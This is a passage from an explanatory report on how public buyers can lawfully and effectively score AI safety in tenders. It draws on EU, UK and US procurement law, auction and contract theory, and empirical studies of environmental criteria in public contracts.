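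The EU is now revising these rules. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a single regulation that would merge three directives and rules from sector-specific laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes overhaul of public procurement rules with €650m savings predicted* (2026). Unlike a directive, it would apply directly in every member state. In *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, welcomed the plan to consider quality by default and noted that the existing rules had allowed buyers to award more than 60% of public contracts to the cheapest offer.

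In *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, the Commission promised greater emphasis on quality, environmental and social considerations, but mentioned no change to the subject-matter link. *Public Procurement Act* (2026), by the free software campaign group FSFE, reported that the proposal was with the Parliament and the Council by late October. FSFE wants them to amend it. The 2014 directive remains the law until they adopt a replacement.

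### British and American rules

The Procurement Act 2023, which replaced Britain's EU-derived rules, still requires award criteria to relate to the subject matter of the contract. Under section 23, criteria must also be sufficiently clear, measurable and specific, and proportionate to the contract's nature, complexity and cost. British buyers may have a little more room than EU ones, because the Act has no counterpart to recital 97 and central government already scores bidders' commitments on matters such as jobs and skills under its social value model. But a question as vague as North Holland's would still be unlikely to count as measurable and specific.

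American federal law has no general ban on scoring corporate policy. Its main constraint is that an agency must evaluate proposals solely on the factors stated in its solicitation, which must include price or cost. An agency that announced "technical approach" as a factor and then marked a bidder down for its company-wide safety policy would risk a protest. Agencies may restrict competition only as far as their needs require, and federal acquisition rules have long called for factors that support a meaningful comparison between proposals.

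A US agency could probably score a developer's safety framework if it announced this in advance and explained why the purchase needed it. Agencies already score companies on past performance. But the factor would have to distinguish between bidders, and awarding points just for having a framework would not do that once every serious bidder had one.

### Scoring test results for the system on offer

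Test results for the system that a city would actually receive clearly relate to the subject matter of the contract, but the difficulty is verifying them. Suppose the city buying the housing-benefit assistant gives 10 points for accuracy. It could publish the kinds of claims in the test, its definition of an error and the points for each error rate. It could probably keep the claims themselves secret. It could then run every bidder's system on the same 500 past claims, so it would not have to rely on the bidders' word.

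A cheaper design would let bidders submit their own results. *EVN and Wienstrom* lets a buyer rely on information and proof from bidders as long as it can verify them. The city should prescribe the test, because it cannot objectively compare accuracy figures from different tests. It should also ask for the outputs and the exact model version, and reserve the right to rerun a sample. A bidder that refuses this access should earn no points, even if its figures are true.

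The link weakens as the evidence becomes less specific to the product. Points for the number of safety evaluations a developer has run on all its models would resemble the Austrian points for surplus electricity, because they would reward large companies for work on systems the city is not buying. Results from an earlier version of the same model are harder to judge, because they are relevant only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, which the city may not know.

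The supplier may also change the model after winning the contract. By analogy with the rule on staff, the contract could name the version that earned the points and allow a replacement only if it does at least as well on the same test.

### Scoring a company-wide safety framework

Several large AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing their models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, and set out the safeguards they will apply at each level of risk. EU law almost certainly bars a city from awarding points for having such a framework, because the city would be scoring general corporate policy.

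Recital 97 is the most direct obstacle, but the case law raises others. A framework covers models that the city will never use, just as the Austrian criterion covered electricity that the offices would never consume. A small firm with a safe, narrow product may have no framework because it needs none, and it would lose points to a larger competitor for a reason unconnected with housing benefit. Verification would also be difficult, because the city can read the document but can hardly check whether the developer follows it in its own laboratories.

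Helsinki also gave points for a certified environmental programme, and HKL and Concordia each earned the maximum. Concordia challenged only the points for the buses, so the Court never ruled on the programme criterion.

Article 67 itself supports a much better argument, because it allows a buyer to score the specific process of production. A developer trains a model once and sells it to thousands of customers, so the testing it carries out under its framework before release is part of how it made the model the city is buying. Fair-trade sugar could earn points for the terms on which an importer bought it, so a model should be able to earn points for the checks it went through. Article 67 also covers later stages of the life cycle, which would include the developer's monitoring of the model while the city uses it.

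This argument seems right, but it doesn't justify awarding points for the framework itself. The city would have to ask which tests the developer ran on this model, what it found and which safeguards it added as a result. The tests would also need some relevance to the city's use, and an evaluation of biological-weapons knowledge has little to do with rent support. A bidder without a framework could earn full points by showing that it had done equivalent work. None of the three judgments concerned software, so a court could rule somewhat differently on it, particularly for a general-purpose assistant whose uses the buyer cannot list in advance.

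Using the framework as a selection criterion would not avoid the problem. North Holland's demand was a selection criterion, and it failed. The 2014 directive still limits selection criteria to matters such as financial standing and technical ability, and requires them to be related and proportionate to the contract. The Court did accept that a buyer may ask how bidders check the technical quality of products similar to those it is buying. A city could therefore ask how a firm tests decision-support systems before release, or request an independent certificate of its quality controls. But if the bidder did not build the model, its answers may reveal little about the developer. The city may also exclude a firm that showed major deficiencies in earlier public contracts.

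A contract performance clause gives the city more freedom. The city could require that the model it receives, and each later version, pass specified tests before caseworkers use it, and that the results go to the city. In the coffee case the Court accepted that fair-trade terms for the goods supplied could be contract performance conditions. But recital 97 applies to contract conditions as well as criteria, so the city could not require the supplier to maintain a company-wide policy.

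The city should copy those tests into the contract instead of referring to the developer's framework, because the developer can rewrite its framework at any time. The Court wanted North Holland to spell out the standards behind its labels partly because those standards could also change.

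## What economic theory predicts about scored requirements

A city that has found a lawful way to score AI safety still has to work out how bidders will respond. Economists have modeled this problem mathematically, starting with assumptions about what the buyer and the supplier know and want, then deriving what a profit-seeking supplier would do. In these models, awarding points for quality can improve it if the buyer is able to measure and enforce it. The results are much less encouraging for quality that the buyer can't measure, which probably includes a good deal of AI safety.

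### How a formula puts a price on quality

In a scoring auction, the buyer publishes a formula, each supplier offers a price and a level of quality, and the offer with the highest score wins. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed such auctions for government purchasing. Quality in this model is a single number. A court can enforce it, as Camboni points out in a later study of entrants and incumbents. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, allowed for several kinds of quality and for firms with different strengths. For example, one firm might build a basic benefits assistant cheaply but find extra testing expensive, while its rival finds the testing cheaper and the basic assistant more expensive.

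American highway agencies use a simple scoring auction called A+B bidding. The agency takes each contractor's price and adds a charge for every day of roadworks, based on the time that drivers lose. The lowest total wins. If the charge is $20,000 a day, a contractor that can finish a day sooner for $15,000 should do so, because it can then add up to $20,000 to its price without worsening its score. If finishing a day sooner would cost $25,000, it should take the extra day. The contractor can make this choice without knowing anything about its rivals, so competition affects how much profit it adds to its price but not how quickly it offers to finish.

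Safety marks should work in much the same way. The formula assigns a monetary value to each improvement, and a bidder supplies the improvements that cost it less than that value. Asker and Cantillon proved that a single number can capture a firm's strength in the auction: the largest possible difference between the value the formula assigns to its quality and its cost of supplying it. This holds if the score falls in a straight line as the price rises and firms' costs are independent of each other.

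Che found that a buyer can do best by rewarding quality a little less than the buyer values it. If the formula rewards quality at its full value, a firm that is far ahead on quality can charge for most of its lead. A smaller reward narrows the lead and makes the firm compete harder on price. The buyer has to stick to the formula once the bids arrive, even if it would then prefer a different one, and tender law makes that fairly easy for a public body. But this result assumes that the buyer has counted all the benefits of quality. A city that ignores the harm a wrong refusal does to a claimant already undervalues safety, so it should be wary of reducing the reward further.

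Real bidders seem to respond to scoring rules. *Suppliers' Behavior in Competitive Tendering* (Albano, Dini and Zampino, 2008) studied IT services contracts awarded by Italy's public procurement agency. The scoring rule appeared to influence the mix of price and quality a firm offered much more than the firm's past experience did. *Scoring rules in experimental procurement* (Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) had people compete for contracts in a laboratory under two different weightings of quality and price. Changing the weights greatly changed the strategic situation and affected efficiency. The participants disliked risk and tended to underbid, so their behavior differed somewhat from that of the firms in the models.

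### One tender, marked two ways

Suppose a British city buying the housing-benefit assistant gives up to 60 marks for price, 10 for safety and 30 for other matters, and two bids tie on those other matters. Price marks are again proportional to the lowest price divided by the bid's own price, so the cheapest bid earns all 60. According to *How we evaluate tender submissions*, the cheapest bid usually earns full marks for price at Cambridge City Council too. Bid A costs £10.0 million and bid B costs £10.4 million, so B earns 60 × 10.0 ÷ 10.4, or 57.7.

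The city could score safety by running both systems on the same past claims and checking what happens when a caseworker overrides a recommendation. Or it could score written answers about safety. Suppose A has a weaker system but a very good bid writer.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price marks | 60 | 57.7 |
| Safety marks, on substance | 2 | 9 |
| Total, leaving out the tied marks | 62 | 66.7 |
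| Safety marks, on written answers | 7 | 9 |
| Total, leaving out the tied marks | 67 | 66.7 |

If the city marks substance, B wins comfortably. B could have charged up to about £11.3 million before A caught up, so its better safety was worth £1.3 million under the formula. If A's well-written answer earns 7, that value falls to about £345,000, and B loses because it charges £400,000 more than A. The criteria weights and both firms' products are the same in each case. Next time, B would have a good reason to spend less on safety and more on writing.

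A criterion's weight only sets the maximum effect it can have. Marks that every bidder earns cancel out, so only the differences between bidders affect the ranking. Price has a weight of 60 here, but under the ratio formula a bidder would have to charge twice the lowest price to lose half of those marks. A 4% difference in price loses B only 2.3 marks. Safety has a weight of only 10, yet it separates the bids by 7 marks when the city tests the systems, three times the effect of price. When the city scores written answers instead, safety separates the bids by only 2 marks, and price decides the contract. The spread of marks is therefore a better measure of a criterion's effect than its stated weight. Evaluators who cautiously give every competent answer a 7 or an 8 have, in effect, reduced a 10-mark criterion to a 1-mark one.

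The Pensions Regulator's *Competitive tendering evaluation* (2023) lists the marks of four bidders for one British contract. Their quality marks ranged from 38.6 to 51, while their price marks ranged only from 24.34 to 25. Two firms were well behind on quality, but the other two tied at 51, so a difference of 0.66 marks on price decided the contract. A criterion on which marks barely differ can still decide a contract if the bids are level on everything else.

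### The choice of formula

The ratio formula in this example is one of many. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) collects 38 ways of combining price and quality, and applies 27 of them to 382 real tenders run in 2011 and 2012 by public bodies such as municipalities and hospitals. Any two formulas picked the same winner in 62% to 100% of the tenders, depending on the pair. Some formulas consistently favoured cheaper bids. For a city deciding whether safety should get 8 or 10 marks, the choice of formula may matter as much.

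Most of the 38 formulas are relative, meaning a bid's marks depend partly on the other bids. The ratio formula is relative because it uses the lowest price, so a losing bid can change the winner. Suppose a third firm offers a poor system for £8 million, earns no marks for safety and does badly enough on the other criteria to lose. Its low price cuts A's price marks to 48 and B's to 46.2. With the marks for written answers, A now has 55 and B has 55.2, so B wins a contract it would have lost if the third firm had not bid.

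Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch case of this kind of reversal, which is known as a ranking paradox. A municipality rejected the winning supplier after its first delivery because the product lacked a feature the supplier had promised. The municipality then rescored the remaining bids with its relative formula, and the firm that had originally come third won. The original runner-up sued and lost, because every bidder had known the method in advance. However, the court said the municipality should have been clearer about what it would do if it excluded a supplier.

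Under an absolute formula, a bid's marks depend only on its own price and quality, so bidders can calculate what each mark is worth in money before they decide how much testing to pay for, as the highway contractor could. Asker and Cantillon assume that the score falls in a straight line as price rises, so their results apply only roughly to the ratio formula. Under that formula, a bidder has to guess the lowest price before it can tell what a safety mark is worth. Stilger and colleagues also repeat earlier researchers' advice that a buyer try its formula on imaginary bids before using it. A city could include a cheap bid with a poor safety score and see whether it wins.

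### A minimum standard instead of marks

The city could instead reject any system that scores below 6 in the safety test, and give no marks for scoring higher. If the firms submitted the same systems as before, A's would fail with a score of 2 and B would win. But the firms know the rule before they bid, so A would have a reason to raise its system's score to 6, if it could do so cheaply enough, and B would have a reason to lower its system's score from 9 to 6 and cut its price.

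Asker and Cantillon proved that a buyer is always better off with a scoring auction than with a minimum standard and an award on price alone, as long as the scoring formula matches the buyer's true preferences. When price alone decides the award, the buyer misses improvements that some firms could have made for less than the buyer thinks they are worth.

They also state that all their results depend on quality being contractible, meaning that the buyer can write it into an enforceable contract. A formula for marking essays about safety doesn't meet this condition. A minimum score in a real test may well give the city a safer system than 10 marks for a written answer, but the benefit comes mainly from the test rather than the minimum. If the city instead required a minimum of 6 for the written answer, A would pass with its 7 and then win on price.

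A pass/fail rule also makes sense when doing better than the minimum has little value. For example, a caseworker either can or can't reverse a recommendation before it takes effect. By contrast, fewer errors are always better, so a city could set a maximum error rate and award marks for going below it, as the buyer of the Maltese school did for energy. It should not set the maximum so low that only one firm can qualify, since that firm would have little reason to keep its price down.

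### Effort moves to what the buyer measures

Even a good test covers only part of what a city wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker or contractor who divides limited effort between several tasks. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the tests. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

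In the model, an agent (the supplier) chooses how much effort to give each task, and a principal (the buyer) pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured results. The agent dislikes risk, and the measurements contain random errors. If there are two tasks and the buyer can measure only the first, the best rate of reward is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator matters most here. B₁ and B₂ are the value to the buyer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit it puts into the measured one. The denominator reduces the reward if the measure is noisy (σ²) and the agent is risk-averse (r).

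Suppose an extra day spent improving the housing-benefit assistant's accuracy on past claims is worth £1,000 to the city. The supplier takes half of that day from the engineers who look for new kinds of error, whose work is worth £3,000 a day. The city gains £1,000 and loses £1,500, so it shouldn't reward the extra accuracy at all. If the engineers' work were worth only £1,000 a day, the reward would still make sense but should be smaller than the value of accuracy alone would suggest.

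When work on a measured task also makes another task easier, the buyer should reward the measured task more than its own value would justify. For example, a supplier that builds detailed logs to pass a traceability test can also use them to investigate complaints. Before awarding marks for a test, a city should therefore consider what other work the supplier will stop doing to pass it, and what other work the preparation will make easier.

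Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that a fixed fee is sometimes best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Their example is home renovation, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive and commercial building contracts often have such terms. They argue that a homeowner can measure time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without this unmeasured work, and the contractor can shift effort freely between tasks, any bonus for speed pulls all the effort into speed.

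This does not justify dropping safety from the marks, because the result assumes that the contractor will do some good work without extra pay and will divide its time as the homeowner asks. That seems plausible for a builder who takes pride in the job, but less so for an AI supplier that has just cut its price to win a tender. Award marks also differ from a bonus because they stop motivating the supplier once the city signs, unless the contract repeats the promises that earned them.

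Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A city could let suppliers compete on accuracy and pay a separate team a fixed fee to look for harmful patterns in the refusals. The supplier could then work to raise its accuracy score without taking time away from that search. This would cost more, and the team would still need access to the system.

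### Savings that the contract allows

Suppliers can also save money in ways that nobody thought to prohibit. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models such gaps to explain when governments should run a service themselves. In the model, a contract covers a basic service. After signing it, the contractor can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. Neither breaks the contract, and although both sides can see what has happened, they cannot prove it to a court.

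A private contractor keeps all the savings from a cost cut and bears none of the loss of quality. It therefore puts effort e into cutting costs until the last pound of effort saves exactly one pound, or c′(e) = 1, where c is the saving. The public would want it to stop earlier, at c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where b is the loss of quality. The contractor also does too little to improve quality, because it has to negotiate a payment for each improvement and expects to get only half the gain. A public employee needs permission for either kind of change, and so has less reason than the contractor to cut costs or improve quality.

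Suppose the supplier of the housing-benefit assistant saves £200,000 by switching long or complicated claims to a cheaper model, causing delays and appeals that cost claimants £150,000. The supplier would switch even if the harm were £500,000, because it would pay none of it. Hart and colleagues assume that the loss of quality never outweighs the saving, and they acknowledge that this assumption is important. It could easily fail for benefit claims, where a small saving per claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The city may also be unable to see the loss, which would leave it worse off than in their model.

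"The Proper Scope of Government" applies its model to American prisons, where private firms' costs were about 10% lower than the government's. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but most of them required written policies and procedures, not results. Its mandatory standard on the use of force was fairly vague. In a comparison by the state of Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. The state suggested that different reporting practices might explain some of the gap. Despite the gap, it rated all three prisons as very high quality.

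In the model, private suppliers are the better choice where cost-cutting does little damage, as in rubbish collection, or where the buyer can specify performance well, as in weapons procurement. An AI system can meet the second condition if the city has a good test for it. Competition after the contract begins, which the model mostly leaves out, would also help if users could judge quality and go elsewhere, but housing-benefit claimants can't choose a different council's assistant.

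### When it pays to keep a promise

Filling a gap in the contract helps only if the supplier does what it promised. Hart and colleagues describe ESMOR, a firm that won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey by significantly underbidding a competitor, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified the types of guards ESMOR should hire, but the firm found it could comply by hiring former warehouse guards. It broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce them. Detainees rioted in June 1995.

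A little arithmetic shows when a supplier that cares only about money will keep a promise. Let S be what it saves by breaking the promise, p the probability that the buyer detects the breach, and F the penalty. Breaking the promise gains the supplier S for certain and costs it F with probability p, so its expected gain is S − pF. It keeps the promise only if:

p × F > S

Suppose the supplier has promised to retest the assistant before each model change, and skipping the tests would save it £200,000. If the city has a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed £2 million, about a fifth of the price in the earlier tender, to deter the supplier from skipping them. If the city has a 50% chance, a penalty of just over £400,000 is enough. If the city penalises only half of the breaches it finds, a 10% chance of detection becomes a 5% chance of a penalty, and the penalty must exceed £4 million.

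The size of a penalty has practical limits. English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, and a small supplier may be unable to pay a large one. Under the 25% cap in GSA's final AI clause, a contractor would owe at most $2.5 million in decommissioning costs on a $10 million order. With a 10% chance of detection, that sum could deter a breach that saves the contractor $200,000 but not one that saves $300,000, although losing the rest of the contract would add to the deterrent. Raising the chance of detection, for example by rerunning the tests on a few unannounced dates, is usually more practical.

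Weak enforcement can also change who wins the contract. Suppose the penalty is only £500,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected penalty is £50,000. If B in the earlier tender planned to skip £200,000 of promised retesting, it would expect to be £150,000 better off. It could take that amount off its price and earn 58.5 price marks instead of 57.7. With its 9 safety marks, it would then beat A by 67.5 to 67, winning on a promise it did not intend to keep. The EU's highest court objected to the same unfairness in the Austrian electricity case.

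### Reputation, professional pride and few bidders

These calculations treat each contract as a single event. Dimitri, Piga and Spagnolo warn in *Handbook of Procurement* that a large buyer who neglects repeated dealings with suppliers could suffer on both price and quality. A supplier that expects more work has more to lose from a breach. If a proven breach would cost it £1.5 million in profits from future contracts, the penalty in the retesting example needs to exceed only £500,000. But the buyers awarding those contracts have to know about the breach and count it against the supplier, as the Italian utility Acea did when it began to use its audits of contractors in later awards. Otherwise, the supplier's reputation depends largely on its own marketing.

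Some people also do careful work because they think it is right. An engineer may refuse to release a model they consider unsafe, whether or not the contract pays for the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom partly allow for this, since their agents do some work without incentives, but in the other models the supplier is a firm that maximises profit. The condition p × F > S is therefore probably too pessimistic for a large company with an active safety team. It may fit better when managers under pressure to meet a budget decide which tests to skip.

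A strict safety requirement could also reduce the number of bidders, a risk that researchers have examined for environmental criteria using Swedish tender data. The median tender that Stilger and colleagues studied already had only four bidders, and some had two. With so few bidders, the city's penalties are less credible. If no other firm can supply the housing-benefit assistant, the supplier knows that the city is unlikely to end the contract over a missed retest.

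## Statistical studies of environmental criteria in tenders

If suppliers respond to a requirement only as far as the buyer can measure and enforce it, records of real tenders should show this. Researchers have many such records for environmental criteria, partly because European buyers must publish notices of their larger contracts in an online database, Tenders Electronic Daily. Most studies use these records to examine what buyers ask for and who bids, and a few follow the winning firms for years afterwards.

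### How often buyers use environmental criteria

Yu, Morotomi and Yu (2020), in *What Influences Adoption of Green Award Criteria in a Public Contract?*, searched about 234,000 award notices from 33 European countries in 2018. They counted a contract as green if its award criteria contained a word such as "sustainable" or a term for emissions, ecolabels or life-cycle costs. By this test 9.5% of contracts were green, but they made up 21.8% of the total value, so green contracts were larger on average. Buyers who purchased jointly with others were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use green criteria. Buyers who held a competitive dialogue, in which they discuss possible solutions with bidders before inviting final offers, were 19 points more likely. Buyers in health and social services, the sector closest to a housing-benefit office, were more than 5 points less likely to use green criteria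 than buyers elsewhere.

A word search is crude. It may count a phrase like "working environment", it treats a passing mention the same as a demanding test, and it covers only one of the four places where a requirement can appear.

*Green public procurement in civil infrastructure construction* (Montalbán-Domingo, Torres-Machi and colleagues, 2023) covers the full documents of 343 tenders for roads, railways, ports, airports and water works in 11 countries, including Spain, Peru, Australia and the United States. More than 90% of the tenders contained some environmental criterion. These criteria appeared in the technical specifications or performance clauses (counted together) of 87% of tenders, the selection criteria of 34%, and the award criteria of only 21%.

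The pattern is similar in Bulgaria. Poltoratskaia, Fazekas and colleagues (2024), in *Green Is Less Greedy*, estimated that green purchases made up 10% to 20% of the country's procurement spending between 2011 and 2019. Buyers put most of the green wording in titles, technical requirements and product descriptions, and very little in award criteria.

Buyers therefore seem to prefer putting environmental demands in the parts of a tender where bidders cannot trade them against price. This should make the demands stronger, depending on what they require. Buyers asked for an environmental management plan in 86% of the 343 infrastructure tenders. They mentioned energy in only 15%, and asked for renewable energy in 3% and eco-labelled materials in 0.3%. Infrastructure buyers seem to favour asking for documents, such as these plans, as much as AI buyers do. The sample included only tenders whose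 documents were free online, so the exact percentages may not hold for infrastructure tenders in general.

### How much the criteria weigh

Tenders that score environmental criteria usually give them little weight. *Environmental Criteria in the Spanish Public Works Procurement Process* (Fuentes-Bargues, González-Cruz and González-Gaya, 2017) examined 100 Spanish tenders for buildings and civil engineering works, mostly from 2010 and 2011. Environmental criteria appeared in 35 of them, with an average weight of 5.7 points out of 100. The highest weight was 15 and the most common was 5. Price averaged 47.6 points.

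Under the ratio formula from the earlier housing-benefit examples, a bidder with all 5.7 environmental points could charge about 14% more than a rival with none and still tie, but a lead of one point would be worth only about 2%. The Spanish tenders gave evaluators little help in telling the bids apart. Evaluators scored every environmental criterion by judgement, with no minimum standard and no set points for particular measures. In six of the 35 tenders, the criterion had a title, such as "Investment in Environmental Program", but no description. This probably led evaluators to give cautious, closely bunched marks.

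Fuentes-Bargues and colleagues also review studies from other countries. In Danish, Finnish and Swedish tenders, green criteria had an average weight of 3.3%. In a sample of Norwegian IT tenders, they were the third most common award criterion after price and quality, but had the lowest average weight of all. Officials tend to report more green purchasing in questionnaires than researchers would find in the tender documents. A survey that asks agencies about their own AI safeguards may well have the same bias.

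Some governments now set the weight by law. *The Green Transition and Competition in Public Procurement* (Arve and Desrieux, 2024) reports that Norway has required environmental award criteria with a weight of at least 30% since January 2024. A 2021 French law requires buyers to take the environment into account in specifications, award criteria and performance conditions by August 2026. Both reforms are too recent to appear in the studies that follow.

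### Swedish cleaning contracts

Cleaning is a good service for testing how suppliers react to environmental criteria, because its quality varies little and firms rarely lack the capacity to take on another building. Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues (2015), in *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy*, collected data on 337 Swedish cleaning procurements from 2009 and 2010. These procurements covered 722 contracts and drew 4,699 bids from 341 firms.

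The researchers found 28 green criteria and sorted them into six groups. Rules on chemicals appeared in 72% of procurements, eco-labelled cleaning products in 62%, and an environmental management system (a firm's procedures for controlling its environmental impact) in 61%. Some 48% contained other environmental demands and 3% set standards for vehicles. In only 10% of procurements, the buyer said it planned to monitor whether the supplier met its environmental obligations.

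The study then estimated how each group of criteria affected whether a firm bid, how many bids a contract attracted, and whether a bid passed the mandatory requirements. The researchers assumed that a firm could have bid for a contract if it had bid for any contract in the same local labour market. They controlled for the size and type of contract and for each firm's lasting characteristics, in effect comparing the same firm's behaviour across tenders with different criteria.

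Most green criteria had little effect on who bid. The main exception was requiring a management system, which was associated with roughly a fifth fewer bids. Eco-label rules made individual firms slightly more likely to bid, perhaps because firms that already used labelled products expected to do well, but the number of bids did not noticeably change. Vehicle standards were associated with more bids, though only about ten procurements had them.

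Some criteria also raised the risk of disqualification. For a firm with 20 to 49 employees, the average size, the estimates imply that a management-system requirement cut the odds of passing by about 60%, and rules on chemicals by over a third. Firms without a certificate could describe their system in their own documents, which may have been incomplete or hard for officials to interpret. The chemical rules did not deter firms from bidding, so Lundberg and colleagues suggest that bidders did not realise how demanding the rules were until they failed them. The disqualification results are fairly uncertain, because when the researchers plotted the effects by firm size, they generally could not rule out that a criterion had no effect.

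Bids were more likely to pass when the buyer had announced monitoring. The researchers think bidders may have taken this as a sign that the buyer was serious, and so prepared better bids. The few buyers who planned to monitor may also have written clearer requirements.

ISO 14001, the best-known standard for environmental management systems, does not require any particular level of environmental performance. Buyers could therefore learn little about how suppliers would clean from the management-system criterion, even though it had the largest effect on suppliers. A city that required every bidder to have a certified AI governance system would probably have the same problem.

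Even that result depended on the method. When the researchers treated all 341 firms as possible bidders for every contract, the management-system requirement no longer had a clear effect on whether a firm bid, and none of the six groups of criteria had a clear effect on the number of bidders. The finding that green criteria had a weak effect on bidding is better supported than any of the exceptions to it.

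Lundberg and colleagues concluded that green procurement has little or no potential as an environmental policy. They reasoned that a criterion that was costly to meet would deter some firms from bidding, so one that deterred hardly any probably changed nothing. But they had no data on products or emissions, so they could not distinguish firms that switched to cleaner products in order to bid from firms that had always used them. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that they could not identify the environmental objective behind the criteria in any of the procurements, and that nine in ten buyers had no stated plan to check compliance.

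*Market response to environmental policy via public procurement*, a follow-up to the cleaning study, covers two periods in which Swedish rules set different environmental goals, and includes bid prices. According to Arve and Desrieux, it again found only a weak effect on suppliers.

### Do green criteria drive bidders away?

Studies of French tenders disagree on whether environmental requirements reduce the number of bidders. Arve and Desrieux studied contracts from 2017 onward in the 100 largest cities and 22 metropolitan authorities, and found that fewer firms bid when the tender had an environmental award criterion. Deschamps, Maréchal and Morand (2026), in *Environmental Criteria and Clauses in Public Procurement*, analysed 50,000 procedures from 2022 and 2023 and found that both environmental award criteria and environmental performance clauses were associated with more bidders. Deschamps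 (2025), in *Is Green Public Procurement a deterrent for SMEs?*, found no sign in about 10,000 procedures that either instrument deterred small and medium-sized firms. In Bulgaria, Poltoratskaia and colleagues estimated that green contracts were slightly less likely to receive only one bid and that firms new to the market were 3 to 7 percentage points more common.

Either result is plausible in theory. Deschamps and colleagues point out that a green requirement excludes some firms and makes bidding more expensive for others, but also raises the profit the remaining firms can expect, which may attract new ones. The balance between these effects may have shifted in France as more firms became able to comply.

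The samples also differ. Large cities have different suppliers and contracts from small towns. Buyers use green criteria more for some products than others, and a product with few suppliers will have few bidders whatever the criteria. *Are social and environmental clauses a tool for favoritism?*, an analysis of French contracts from 2017, linked the use of environmental clauses to the preferences of the local chief executive. If mayors who care about the environment also run better tenders, a simple comparison will overstate the benefit of the green criteria. Researchers can adjust for the size and type of a contract much more easily than for the quality of the officials.

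The number of bidders is a poor measure of whether a requirement works. If a city's AI safety test cut the field from six bidders to four, officials would need to know whether the two missing firms had unsafe products or struggled with the forms.

### American contracts for recycled products

In *The greener, the better?*, Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida (2024) studied the firms that won green contracts and found much larger benefits. They examined an American federal programme for products containing recovered materials, such as recycled paper. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists 61 types of product, which federal agencies must buy with the highest recovered content practicable. Agencies can make an exception if a product costs too much, arrives too late, performs badly or has too few suppliers, but they did so for only 0.4% of the contracts covered. The programme accounts for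 about $88 billion a year, roughly a sixth of federal procurement.

For most products, the EPA publishes the range of recovered content available on the market. It advises agencies to use that range instead of a minimum, because manufacturers might treat a minimum as all they need to achieve. With the published range, a manufacturer can see how its product compares with the best one available.

The researchers matched federal contract records with the accounts and reported emissions of 1,023 listed companies from 2007 to 2019. Of these, 356 won at least one green contract. The winners were about twice as large as the other firms, which would make a direct comparison misleading, so the researchers compared changes in emissions, a method called difference-in-differences. If a company won its first green contract in 2012, they measured how its emissions had changed since 2011 and subtracted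 the change over the same years among firms that never won one. They repeated this for each year's new winners and averaged the results.

Permanent differences between the two groups cancel out in this calculation, but it still assumes that winners and other firms would have changed in parallel without the contracts. The study found no sign that the two groups' emissions, relative to size, were diverging in the years before the first contract. This also suggests that agencies were not simply picking firms that were already getting cleaner.

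Winning a green contract reduced a company's emission intensity, its greenhouse-gas emissions per dollar of assets, by about 5%. The reduction became statistically clear in the second year and grew over time. It was about 13% for firms with above-median green sales and under 5% for the rest. Labour productivity, measured as revenue per employee, rose by about 10% over several years. Winners also spent a larger share of revenue on research and development, which Chiappinelli and colleagues think is the main reason for both improvements.

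These results are impressive, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. The estimated fall in total emissions, about 21%, was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Emissions per dollar of assets can fall because a company grows, and the winners were already larger than other firms and on a different growth path before their first green contract. The 5% figure was also statistically significant only after adjustment for differences between industries.

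The contracts also seem too small to have changed a whole company's emissions. On average, winners earned $12.9 million a year from green contracts, about 0.04% of their total revenue of $30.9 billion. A manager might have decided both to modernise production, which would lower emissions, and to pursue federal customers. The effect was larger among firms with more green sales, and the results were similar when the researchers compared winners with firms that held only ordinary federal contracts. Both findings support the researchers' explanation, but neither fully excludes the possibility that better-managed firms were more likely to win.

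### Why both findings can be true

The Swedish study, by Lundberg and colleagues, looked at bids over two years, while the American study, by Chiappinelli and colleagues, looked at winners' emissions over as many as twelve years. A study of bids alone would show no response from a manufacturer that bid as it would have anyway, won, and then invested in a cleaner process over the next few years.

The American and Swedish demands also differed. American federal agencies wanted recovered content, measured as a percentage of the product, which a manufacturer can raise and a buyer can compare. A manufacturer that raised it could expect the agencies to want the same thing every year. The Swedish buyers mixed product rules with requirements for management systems and chemical record-keeping. Each Swedish authority also wrote its own tender, so a cleaning firm that adapted to one could not be sure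 that doing so would help it in the next.

Other studies that Chiappinelli and colleagues cite fit this explanation fairly well. In Sweden, public purchases of organic food, which must meet a defined standard, led to more organic farming. In Germany, firms that won green contracts introduced more environmental innovations, though the effect came mostly from small firms. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, by varying how strict a requirement is while keeping the product and the buyers the same. The two programmes also differ in country, industry and firm size, any of which could account for part of the gap.

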